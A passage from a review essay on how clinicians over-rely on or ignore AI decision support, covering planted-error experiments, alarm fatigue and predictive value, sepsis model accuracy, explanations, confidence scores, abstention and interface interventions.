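The doctor now misses 90 per cent of the system's errors instead of 20 per cent, and would look far more biased in an experiment. But fewer than half as many patients get wrong advice that nobody catches. If the system's accuracy then falls back to 90 per cent, perhaps because the hospital starts admitting different patients, a doctor who keeps the new habit will let through 90 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations.

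Clinicians may also become worse at checking. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a study of doctors who had begun to use software that points out possible growths during colonoscopy. When they worked without it, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the software arrived. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed in the meantime.

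### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The simplest way to study over-reliance is to give clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were not, and the researchers chose at random which cases got the inaccurate ones. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the experiment's conditions attributed it to an AI system and half to an experienced radiologist.

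With accurate advice, the radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often and the other physicians about 38 points more often. The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect their diagnoses. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as readily.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians susceptible if they gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. By this measure, 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other physicians were susceptible. Another 28 per cent of the radiologists and 17 per cent of the other physicians gave the right diagnosis both times.

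These figures cover only two wrongly advised cases per doctor, which is too few to tell whether some doctors are gullible and others are not. The published percentages imply that radiologists got about half of these cases right. If each radiologist had had a 50 per cent chance of being right on each case, about 25 per cent would have been wrong twice and 25 per cent right twice, which is close to what happened. The same calculation for the other physicians predicts that 39 per cent would be wrong twice, and 42 per cent were. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured significantly predicted who would be susceptible to wrong advice.

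Differences between the cases mattered more clearly. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss abnormalities even without advice.

Mammography experiments support the same conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied readers with different amounts of experience, and Sánchez reports that accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggestions were wrong.

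Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary references and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

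Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. They put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the group with flawed advice still put the correct diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the cases where that advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who read them than on the group as a whole.

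Jackson and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that measured its effect. That is unusually consistent for this field, and clinicians in real hospitals are probably affected too. The size of the effect there is less certain. Of the 45 studies in the review, 43 were surveys or simulations, and 12 used pretend AI systems whose advice the researchers controlled. The trials also contained far more wrong advice than a hospital should accept. A quarter of the X-ray suggestions were wrong, as were half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan.

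### Wrong answers that clinicians would have given anyway

Neither the X-ray experiment nor the Pakistani trial had a group that worked without advice. They therefore show that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice. A physician who received wrong advice and missed an abnormality behind the heart might also have missed it without advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to separate following wrong advice from ignoring right advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran in the background without showing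 the doctor anything. The researchers planted no errors, so all the assistant's mistakes occurred naturally.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56 per cent of cases where the doctor could see it and 39 per cent where the doctor could not. Roughly two-thirds of the apparent over-reliance was therefore the doctor and the assistant making the same mistake independently. The remaining 17 percentage points might be due to the advice, although the study was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

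The assistant also helped. The share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's three or fewer answers rose from 62 to 75 per cent. (The assistant's maker is among the authors' affiliations, and the unaided doctors had no reference books or other aids, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in a clinic.)

This comparison makes planted errors harder to interpret. Researchers who insert errors usually pick ones that can mislead, while a real system often makes mistakes on cases that doctors would also get wrong. Natural errors may therefore do less extra harm, but doctors are also less likely to notice them.

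### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Under-reliance can be just as strong. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists in an online study in mid-2023. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". They then saw a rating attributed to an AI system and could revise their own. The researchers told them at the start that the system was about 80 per cent accurate, and arranged for it to be wrong on five of the 24.

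| Dermatologist's first answer | AI advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists ended with the right answer only 10 per cent of the time when they were wrong at first and the advice was right (the RAIR). They kept the right answer 86 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong (the RSR). Their accuracy rose from 64 to 65 per cent. It would have been 79 per cent if they had always adopted the system's answers.

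The dermatologists seem to have been cautious about all the advice, right or wrong. On average they moved the slider only about a tenth of the way towards the system's rating, and only slightly further when it was correct. The two rates add up to less than 100 per cent, which would normally mean that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but the scoring probably explains this. A rating for a malignant lesion counted as right only if it was above 60. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 after wrong advice went from right to wrong, while one who moved from 35 to 55 after right advice moved twice as far but was still wrong. The RAIR of 10 per cent therefore understates how much the dermatologists used correct advice, though they clearly did not use it much.

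Even so, wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7 percentage points on the lesions where it appeared, while correct advice raised it by 3. Overall accuracy still rose slightly because the system gave nearly four times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. If the system had been only 69 per cent accurate and the dermatologists had responded to its advice in the same way, their accuracy would not have improved.

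The study doesn't show why the dermatologists changed their diagnoses so little. They may have overestimated how well they could judge a lesion from a picture, or they may have been reluctant to change a diagnosis without examining the patient. The researchers chose the system's errors without regard to how hard each lesion was to diagnose, so some errors were probably on easy lesions, and a dermatologist would find those easier to reject than the errors a system makes in practice.

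### When most alarms are false

The dermatologists ignored advice that was usually right. Clinicians who work with alarms, however, often get advice that is usually wrong, because even a quite accurate system can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a condition that 2 per cent of them have. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It sounds for 160 of the 200 ill patients and for 980 of the 9,800 healthy ones. Of the 1,140 alarms, only 14 per cent are true. As a formula, the positive predictive value is

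(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)),

which here is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098). The healthy patients are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Changing one figure at a time shows what would help:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 160 | 980 | 14% |
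| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| Specificity raised to 98% | 160 | 196 | 45% |
| 10% of patients ill | 800 | 900 | 47% |

Detecting every case would hardly help the nurse who answers the alarms. Reducing false alarms, or using the system only on wards where the condition is more common, would help much more.

A 14 per cent chance of serious illness may still justify a visit. If each visit takes ten minutes, staff spend about 71 minutes on visits for every ill patient they find, which seems a good use of time if the condition is sepsis. But suppose the staff had already recognised 120 of the 160 patients as ill. The alarms then help them find only 40 more, with nearly five hours of visits for each one. On a busy ward, that time might do more good elsewhere, so a nurse who stops answering most alarms may be acting reasonably.

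Ignoring alarms is harmful when nurses start to ignore true ones too. A nurse who answers a random fifth of the alarms will reach 32 of the 160 ill patients. A nurse who glances at each patient's chart first might dismiss 700 of the false alarms and only 16 of the true ones. She would then reach 144 ill patients, and about a third of the alarms she answered would be true. But glancing at charts takes effort, and her experience gives her little reason to do it. After answering ten alarms, she has about a one-in-five chance of never having seen a true one.

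Drug alerts are harder to assess because a doctor who overrides one is not necessarily ignoring good advice. The record may list a penicillin allergy because the patient once had an upset stomach after taking the drug, or the alert may concern an interaction that the doctor is already monitoring with blood tests. To measure under-reliance, a hospital therefore has to judge whether each override was appropriate rather than just count overrides.

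Doctors can ignore most of the important alerts even when most of their overrides are appropriate. Suppose they override 90 of 100 alerts, and reviewers decide that 80 of the overrides were appropriate. The other ten overrides dismissed important alerts. If only five of the ten accepted alerts were important, the doctors ignored ten of the 15 important alerts, although nearly nine in ten of their overrides were sound.

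### A sepsis model that separated patients poorly

The alarm in the example is much better than some that hospitals have used. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning they tested it on patients other than those used to build it. Epic is the records company whose alert the University of Michigan's hospital had turned off during the pandemic. According to Sánchez, the model had an area under the curve of 0.63.

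This measure, often shortened to AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and a coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of the same width, the alarm in the worked example corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93.

Under the same assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.63 that found 80 per cent of the ill patients would also raise alarms for about 64 per cent of the healthy ones. Among 10,000 patients, 200 of them ill, that would mean about 6,300 false alarms, or about 40 for every true one. If the hospital raised the threshold until there were only 980 false alarms, as before, the model would find about 42 of the 200 ill patients. No threshold would make the alarms trustworthy and also catch most of the ill patients,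 so nurses who ignored the alarms would be responding to a real fault.

Sánchez also notes that routine use had not revealed the model's poor calibration. Staff can recognise an absurd alarm when they see the patient, but they cannot observe the model's error rate that way. The AUC applies to the version that Wong and colleagues tested, and cannot be used to judge the accuracy of the software that hospitals run in 2026.

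### Correct advice that changes nothing, and advice that works

False alarms cannot explain every case in which advice has no effect. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies of systems used in real care: a randomised trial of a model that predicted blood clots in hospitalised children, and a study of AI support for triage in emergency departments. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, perhaps rightly in some cases, and patients' outcomes did not change.

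Access to a good adviser can also make little difference. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine on diagnostic cases, using either conventional resources alone or GPT-4 as well. Sánchez gives their scores as 74 per cent without the model and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have ignored correct answers, but a physician who asks a chatbot a narrow question may never see the answer it would have given to the whole case. Such a physician needs to ask a better question, and trusting the model more would not help.

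Clinicians do act on advice from some systems, with good results. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the standard two readings. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

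Breast cancer is rarer among these women than the illness in the worked example, yet false alarms did not overwhelm the programme. In an early analysis of 80,000 women, 2.2 per cent of those in the AI group were recalled for more tests, and more than a quarter of those recalled had cancer. This was possible because specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. In the AI group, that figure describes radiologists and software together, since radiologists decided whom to recall, so it does not show how often they accepted the software's marks. The trial shows that AI support can help clinicians find a rare disease without an unmanageable number of false alarms, but it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

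Detection software has also worked in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, also described by Sánchez, it raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40 to 55 per cent. During a colonoscopy, a doctor can check a flagged spot by looking at it more closely, so a false alarm may take only a few seconds to rule out, and doctors have less reason to get into the habit of ignoring the alerts.

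### Why the same clinician does both

A doctor might silence a sepsis alarm without visiting the patient, then accept a program's report that an X-ray is normal. Both times, the doctor skips a search that seems unlikely to find anything, because the alarm has usually been false and the X-ray program has usually been right. The same reasoning can therefore look like too much suspicion of one machine and too much trust in another. Neither habit helps the doctor notice when the alarm is real or the program is wrong.

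Both failures can also occur with a single system. The dermatologists left 1,245 of their own mistakes uncorrected when the advice was right, and gave up 82 right answers when it was wrong. The 46 physicians who used CORA, the guideline-searching program, also made both kinds of error. People would make both if they followed advice whenever it looked convincing enough, because some correct advice looks doubtful and some wrong advice looks plausible.

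General trust affects how convincing advice has to look before a doctor will follow it. In the hypothetical example below, a doctor and a system disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the system is right on 700 of them. Across the first three rows, the doctor's level of trust changes, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong stays about the same.

| Doctor | Right advice ignored | Wrong advice followed | Total wrong decisions |
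|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 490 | 30 | 520 |
| Moderate trust | 210 | 120 | 330 |
| High trust | 35 | 243 | 278 |
| Moderate trust, better information about each case | 70 | 45 | 115 |

Raising trust from moderate to high prevents 175 cases of ignoring right advice but causes 123 more cases of following wrong advice. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. If following wrong advice is twice as harmful as ignoring right advice, moderate trust is the best of the first three levels. If it is four times as harmful, low trust is the best of the three. A hospital can trade one kind of mistake for the other by telling staff to trust the system more or less, but it can't greatly reduce both that way.

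Küper and colleagues found this trade-off among the dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more adopted correct advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often. The relationship was weak. The paper states that trust explained 24 per cent of the variation in the RAIR and 21 per cent in the RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6 and 4 per cent. The dermatologists answered the trust questions after using the system, so following its advice may also have led them to report more trust.

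No personal trait that the researchers measured improved both the use of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice. Participants who generally trusted technology more tended to use correct advice more but resist wrong advice less, while those with more years of experience tended to show the opposite pattern. Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and liking difficult thinking had no clear effect on how participants responded to either kind of advice.

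In their review, Jackson and colleagues found that experts generally trusted AI less than other clinicians did. Experts also had less to gain from it, so the review suggests that their trust, as a group, may already be about right. This is plausible where experts are more accurate, but it does not fit the dermatologists. Those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1 per cent of the time unaided and the others 63.5 per cent, so both groups had much the same reason to listen to the same adviser, which was 79 per cent accurate.

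Because of this trade-off, campaigning against one kind of failure risks causing the other. A hospital that publicises a serious mistake by its software may make staff more careful, but they may also start to dismiss sound advice. Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw a system make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. Conversely, a hospital that urges staff to stop ignoring a good alarm may also lead them to take the absence of an alarm as proof that a patient is well.

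Changes aimed at a particular cause are more promising. If nurses ignore an alarm because it is usually false, the hospital can raise the alarm's specificity or restrict it to patients at higher risk. If radiologists search less when software reports nothing, the hospital could test whether they are still looking by including some images with abnormalities that the software missed. Neither change requires staff to trust machines more or less in general. The last row of the table describes a doctor whose general trust is still moderate but who can better tell which recommendations are sound. That doctor makes about a third as many mistakes as before, with fewer of both kinds.

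## Information that helps a clinician judge a single recommendation

Developers have tried to help doctors tell sound recommendations from unsound ones by adding information to the advice, such as a percentage, an explanation or a warning. This information can help only if it tends to differ between right and wrong advice. A warning that appears equally often with both does not help a doctor tell them apart. The information also has to add to what the doctor already knows. For example, a warning that an X-ray is blurred does not help a radiologist who can already see the blur.

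### When a stated 80 per cent is accurate

Many systems calculate a number for each possible answer and display the highest as a percentage, known as a confidence score. Researchers call these scores "calibrated" if they match how often the system is right, so that it is right in about 80 per cent of the cases it scores at 80 per cent. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts rain with 90 per cent confidence when it rains on only 70 per cent of those days. This kind of calibration is a property of the software, whereas trust calibration also depends on what a person believes about the software.

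A single case can't show whether a confidence score is accurate, so researchers group cases by score and compare each group's average score with the share the system got right. Suppose a system gives a score of 90 per cent for 600 patients and is right about 510 (85 per cent), and gives 70 per cent for 400 patients and is right about 240 (60 per cent). It is overconfident by 5 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, an average of 7 across all patients. Developers can often correct this by adjusting the displayed scores to match past results.

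An accurate score would be very useful in principle, because a doctor could compare it with the threshold for following unchecked advice, *L*/(*G* + *L*). But a system that is right 80 per cent of the time and states 80 per cent for every patient is perfectly calibrated, and its scores don't show which advice to doubt. An equally accurate system that states 95 per cent for half of the patients and 65 per cent for the rest would be much more helpful. As with the transplant patients in the earlier example, a good average can also hide a group for whom the scores are much too high.

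Confidence scores matter most when the doctor and the system disagree, but they may be least informative then. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with their confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the people and the AI disagreed, using the model's confidence to choose between them worked little better than chance. This is a severe test because the question-writers wrote the questions to be hard for both people and AI, but doctors also tend to ask for help with hard cases.

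### What people do with accurate scores

Nizri and colleagues tested whether more accurate scores change the decisions of online workers rather than clinicians. In one experiment, 150 people saw the forecast chance of rain for a day and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance that the borrower would repay it. Everyone judged 20 cases and saw the outcome of each.

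Some participants saw a neural network's original scores, and others saw scores that the researchers had corrected. The correction reduced the scores' average error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It had no significant effect on how much people trusted the system, and their decisions followed the corrected scores about as closely as the original ones.

That is not surprising, since nobody could notice a nine-point error over 20 cases. Doctors might respond differently if the system being corrected had stated 90 per cent confidence and been right only half the time. Still, the result suggests that a hospital should not expect better scores alone to change behaviour.

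People's decisions followed the scores more closely when the researchers exaggerated them. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If they treat 90 per cent as 80, a system can display 90 per cent when its estimate is 80. However, following a score more closely does not necessarily improve decisions, and part of the effect may be statistical, because spreading scores out tends to raise their correlation with people's ratings. Exaggerated scores also seem a bad idea in medicine, where a doctor may repeat the figure to a patient.

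In earlier work that Nizri and colleagues cite, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to a model's performance, but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. Better decisions also depended on whether the person had enough knowledge that the model lacked. A doctor who learns that a diagnosis is only 60 per cent certain still needs some way to find a better one.

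### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation, unlike a percentage, gives the doctor reasons to check against the patient's case. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules the program had applied. For a model fitted to data, developers usually run a further calculation to estimate which facts or parts of an image most affected the result. A language model explains its recommendation by generating more text.

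An explanation can expose a mistake only if it looks less convincing when the advice is wrong, which may not happen. According to *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, the factors that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may overlap with those behind its wrong ones. For example, the explanation for a sepsis score might list fever and a fast pulse both for a patient with sepsis and for one with influenza.

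Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, observed seven clinicians as they diagnosed fictional patients with balance disorders, a subject none of them had specialised in. Each clinician typed in the facts of a case, saw a diagnosis, a percentage and a list of supporting facts, and then accepted or rejected the diagnosis. The researchers had written all the diagnoses beforehand and made half of them wrong. Four clinicians saw a full list of facts from the patient's history, symptoms and examination, while the other three saw only the examination results.

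| Explanation | Correct diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 12 of 13 | 11 of 15 | 16 of 28 |
| Examination results only | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 14 of 24 |

The clinicians who saw the full list accepted more of both the correct and the wrong diagnoses, and were right about as often as the others. Three of the four trusted the system more by the end, compared with one of the three who saw the short list. One clinician with the full list said, when accepting a diagnosis, "The system knows more than me." Yet the full list contained only facts the clinician had just typed in. Those who saw the short list tended to conclude that the program had ignored the patient's history, and relied more on their own opinions.

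Seven people are too few to show that fuller explanations cause over-reliance, and individual clinicians differed as much as the two groups did. One clinician with the short list accepted all eight diagnoses, while one with the full list accepted only one of four wrong ones.

The percentages had little effect on clinicians, who accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses with a high percentage and 18 of 26 with a low one. This surprised Bussone and colleagues, but they had assigned high and low percentages equally to correct and wrong diagnoses, so clinicians lost no accuracy by ignoring them.

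The clinicians also asked for information to help them check the diagnosis, including how well the disorder fitted the patient and what else might explain the symptoms. Unlike a list of the patient's own symptoms, a list of alternative explanations gives a doctor something to investigate.

A larger study raised the same concern about over-reliance. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, compared four kinds of explanation. Their participants were 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, describes the task, in which the practitioners confirmed or rejected prescriptions after seeing an AI recommendation that might be right or wrong. The explanations were of these kinds:

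- A local explanation gives the facts that counted most for this patient.
- An example-based explanation shows similar cases.
- A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the recommendation to change.
- A global explanation describes how the system reaches its recommendations in general.

The practitioners found two of the four kinds of explanation easier to understand, but Naiseh and colleagues concluded that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports that some of the practitioners, when interviewed, asked what data the model had learned from and how recent it was, worried about the extra work, and wanted guidance on interpreting the explanations. Such guidance matters because a doctor who can't interpret an explanation may take it as a sign that the system is sophisticated.

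### Explanations of a biased model

The balance-disorder study was limited because its explanations contained no clue that the advice was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations more fairly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians judged two cases without AI predictions, three with predictions from an ordinary AI model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

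The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to also see a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

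The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time alone. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI predictions:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have slightly increased the harm or prevented more than half of it. The study shows that heatmaps are an unreliable safeguard, though they may still help.

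The heatmaps contained evidence of the bias, but it was hard to use. A clinician had to notice that the model was responding to bone, remember that bones lose density with age, and infer that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of pneumonia. A plain statement that the patient's age had raised the estimate might have worked better, though the study did not test one.

Heatmaps also seem to add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with the AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

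Explanations look more promising for finding faults before clinicians use a system. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. The prediction might be accurate in the hospital whose records the developers used, but it would fail if priests began to visit every patient. A developer who finds this fault can correct the model for everyone, whereas a doctor relying on explanations has to spot it again with each patient.

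### Asking a language model several times

Different answers from a language model to the same question can also warn a doctor that a recommendation may be wrong. Software could ask the model the same question ten times in the background, group the answers that mean the same thing, and show the doctor how many agreed. This helps if the model's wrong answers vary more than its correct ones, as they might when the model assigns almost equal probability to several answers.

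Suppose a model's usual answer is right for 80 of 100 questions. Its answers vary on 10 of the 20 questions it gets wrong and on 8 of the 80 it gets right. When the answers vary, the usual answer is wrong in 10 of 18 cases, or 56 per cent, so the doctor has a good reason to investigate. When the answers all match, they are still wrong in 10 of 82 cases, or 12 per cent.

Running the model more times would not expose those ten mistakes if it makes them every time, just as rewording did not expose many of Gemma 2's mistakes. Runs can also disagree when two treatments are both reasonable, so disagreement does not always indicate a mistake.

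Agreement between different models is better evidence if they tend to make different mistakes, but it can still mislead. In the trivia tournaments, one of a team's two AI systems sometimes agreed with the team's initial wrong answer. When the other system was correct, these teams failed to adopt its answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be right, but siding with two answers against one is often sensible, and the players could not know which cases were exceptions.

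The studies of run-to-run variation described earlier measured how much models' answers changed, but not how doctors would respond to a warning about that variation. A doctor might investigate the uncertain answers, or might take ten matching answers as proof that the advice is correct and stop checking.

### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low or its answers vary, which researchers call abstention. A stricter rule for when to give advice reduces errors in that advice but leaves the clinician more cases to decide alone.

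Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. It is right in 97 per cent of the 600 cases it is most confident about, 84 per cent of the next 250 and 60 per cent of the last 150. A clinician deciding alone would be right in 80 per cent of the cases in each group. The clinician follows any advice the system gives and decides alone when it gives none.

| Cases the system answers | System's errors | Clinician's errors on the rest | Total errors |
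|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 118 | 0 | 118 |
| 850 | 58 | 30 | 88 |
| 600 | 18 | 80 | 98 |

The system's error rate is lowest in the last row, at 3 per cent, but patients do best in the middle row. The clinician is more accurate than the system on the hardest 150 cases and less accurate on the next 250, so withholding advice helps only on the 150. A developer who reports accuracy only for the cases a system answers can make the system look better by having it answer less often.

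If the clinician were right in only half of the 150 hardest cases, withholding advice on them would raise the total number of errors from 118 to 133. Abstention therefore works best when the clinician is good at the cases that are hard for the system.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, published in 2023, compares physicians with an AI model at identifying acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. Physicians were more accurate on the X-rays about which the model was less confident, and the model was often more accurate on those about which the physicians were unsure. When the model read every X-ray first and passed the ones it was unsure about to physicians, the combination did better than either alone.

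The researchers compared possible ways to divide the work, so their result does not show how physicians would behave once a hospital adopted one. Because the system leaves out uncertain cases, physicians might check the advice it does give less carefully, although 58 of its 850 answers in the middle row of the table are still wrong. Abstention also leaves physicians without help in some of the cases where they most want it. The system could instead list possibilities and mark them as uncertain, which would at least remind physicians what to consider.

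### Asking clinicians to judge the advice

A prompt to consider whether the advice is right takes almost no effort to add. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, 2024) tested one on 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital in August and September 2023. Each physician read 20 cases based on real patients, with three minutes for each. AI Monshin, a program that questions patients in the waiting room, had written the histories and listed ten possible diagnoses for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis in exactly half of them.

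Each physician offered up to three diagnoses of their own. The researchers also asked ten of them, chosen at random, whether the correct diagnosis was on the program's list. Those ten gave the correct diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for the other ten. The difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from about 4 percentage points better with the extra question to 13 points worse, so it excludes the 15-point improvement the researchers had hoped to detect.

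The physicians judged the list correctly in 61.5 per cent of cases, but their success depended heavily on whether it contained the diagnosis:

| Physician's judgement | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "It is not on the list" | 13 | 36 |

The clinicians accepted the list of diagnoses in 151 of 200 cases, although only 100 of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. They accepted 87 of those 100 lists, but rejected only 36 of the 100 that lacked it. When they rejected a list they were usually right (36 of 49 cases), but they did not reject lists often enough.

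The physicians named the correct diagnosis 54.5 per cent of the time when they judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8 per cent when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues describe accurate judgement of the list as a significant contributor to diagnostic accuracy. However, knowing the diagnosis may instead help physicians judge the list, because a physician who has already worked out that the patient has appendicitis can see at once whether it is on the list.

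The prompt asked physicians whether they were sure, but gave them no new information about the patient or the program. Sakamoto and colleagues note that they provided no warning or other material to help physicians recognise excessive trust, and recommend adding such support.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to require clinicians to record their own answer before the system displays its advice. This should keep their first opinion independent, so that a disagreement with the system is informative. If a clinician sees the advice first and agrees with it, neither the clinician nor the hospital can tell whether the clinician would have reached the same conclusion alone.

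Recording an answer first might also make people defend it. The dermatologists described earlier answered first and rarely adopted correct advice when they had started out wrong. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, but they usually adopted correct advice when they had started out wrong. A first answer evidently doesn't determine the final one, but these studies cannot show what effect it had because none included a group that saw the advice immediately.

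The trivia tournaments have the same gap, since every team answered before it saw the AI suggestions. Encouragingly, in 5.5 per cent of cases a team reached the right answer when neither it nor the AI had been right at first. The CORA physicians never did this, perhaps because they answered alone, whereas the trivia players could discuss the suggestions with their teammates.

An extra step also takes time, and a doctor who has to type a diagnosis before every routine drug alert will probably type anything to dismiss the prompt. The step is easier to justify for a few consequential decisions, such as whether a scan shows cancer. It also lets the hospital learn how often the system is right when a doctor and the system disagree.

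### The system's record in the clinician's own hospital

A hospital with such records could show its own results beside the advice. A doctor might see that the system had been right in 46 of the last 50 disagreements about patients over 80. The figure would come from patients much like the doctor's own, and one doctor sees too few outcomes to calculate it alone.

A system's accuracy record describes a group of patients, so it helps a clinician judge a particular recommendation only if the group is narrow enough to separate good advice from bad. But narrow groups contain few cases. If the system was right in 46 of 50 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent, and the threshold at which following the advice becomes worthwhile could fall within that range.

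There is some evidence that people pay attention to a system's record. According to Nizri and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's accuracy, whether stated or observed, affected people's trust more than the confidence score on each prediction did.

The trivia players started with no information about the AI systems and learned how accurate each one was by watching it play. In one part of the game, an AI system could answer before its human teammates and lose points for the team, but the team could "mute" it for the rest of the game. A system's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting systems than they would have by leaving them on, although 73 per cent of the muting decisions came later than ideal.

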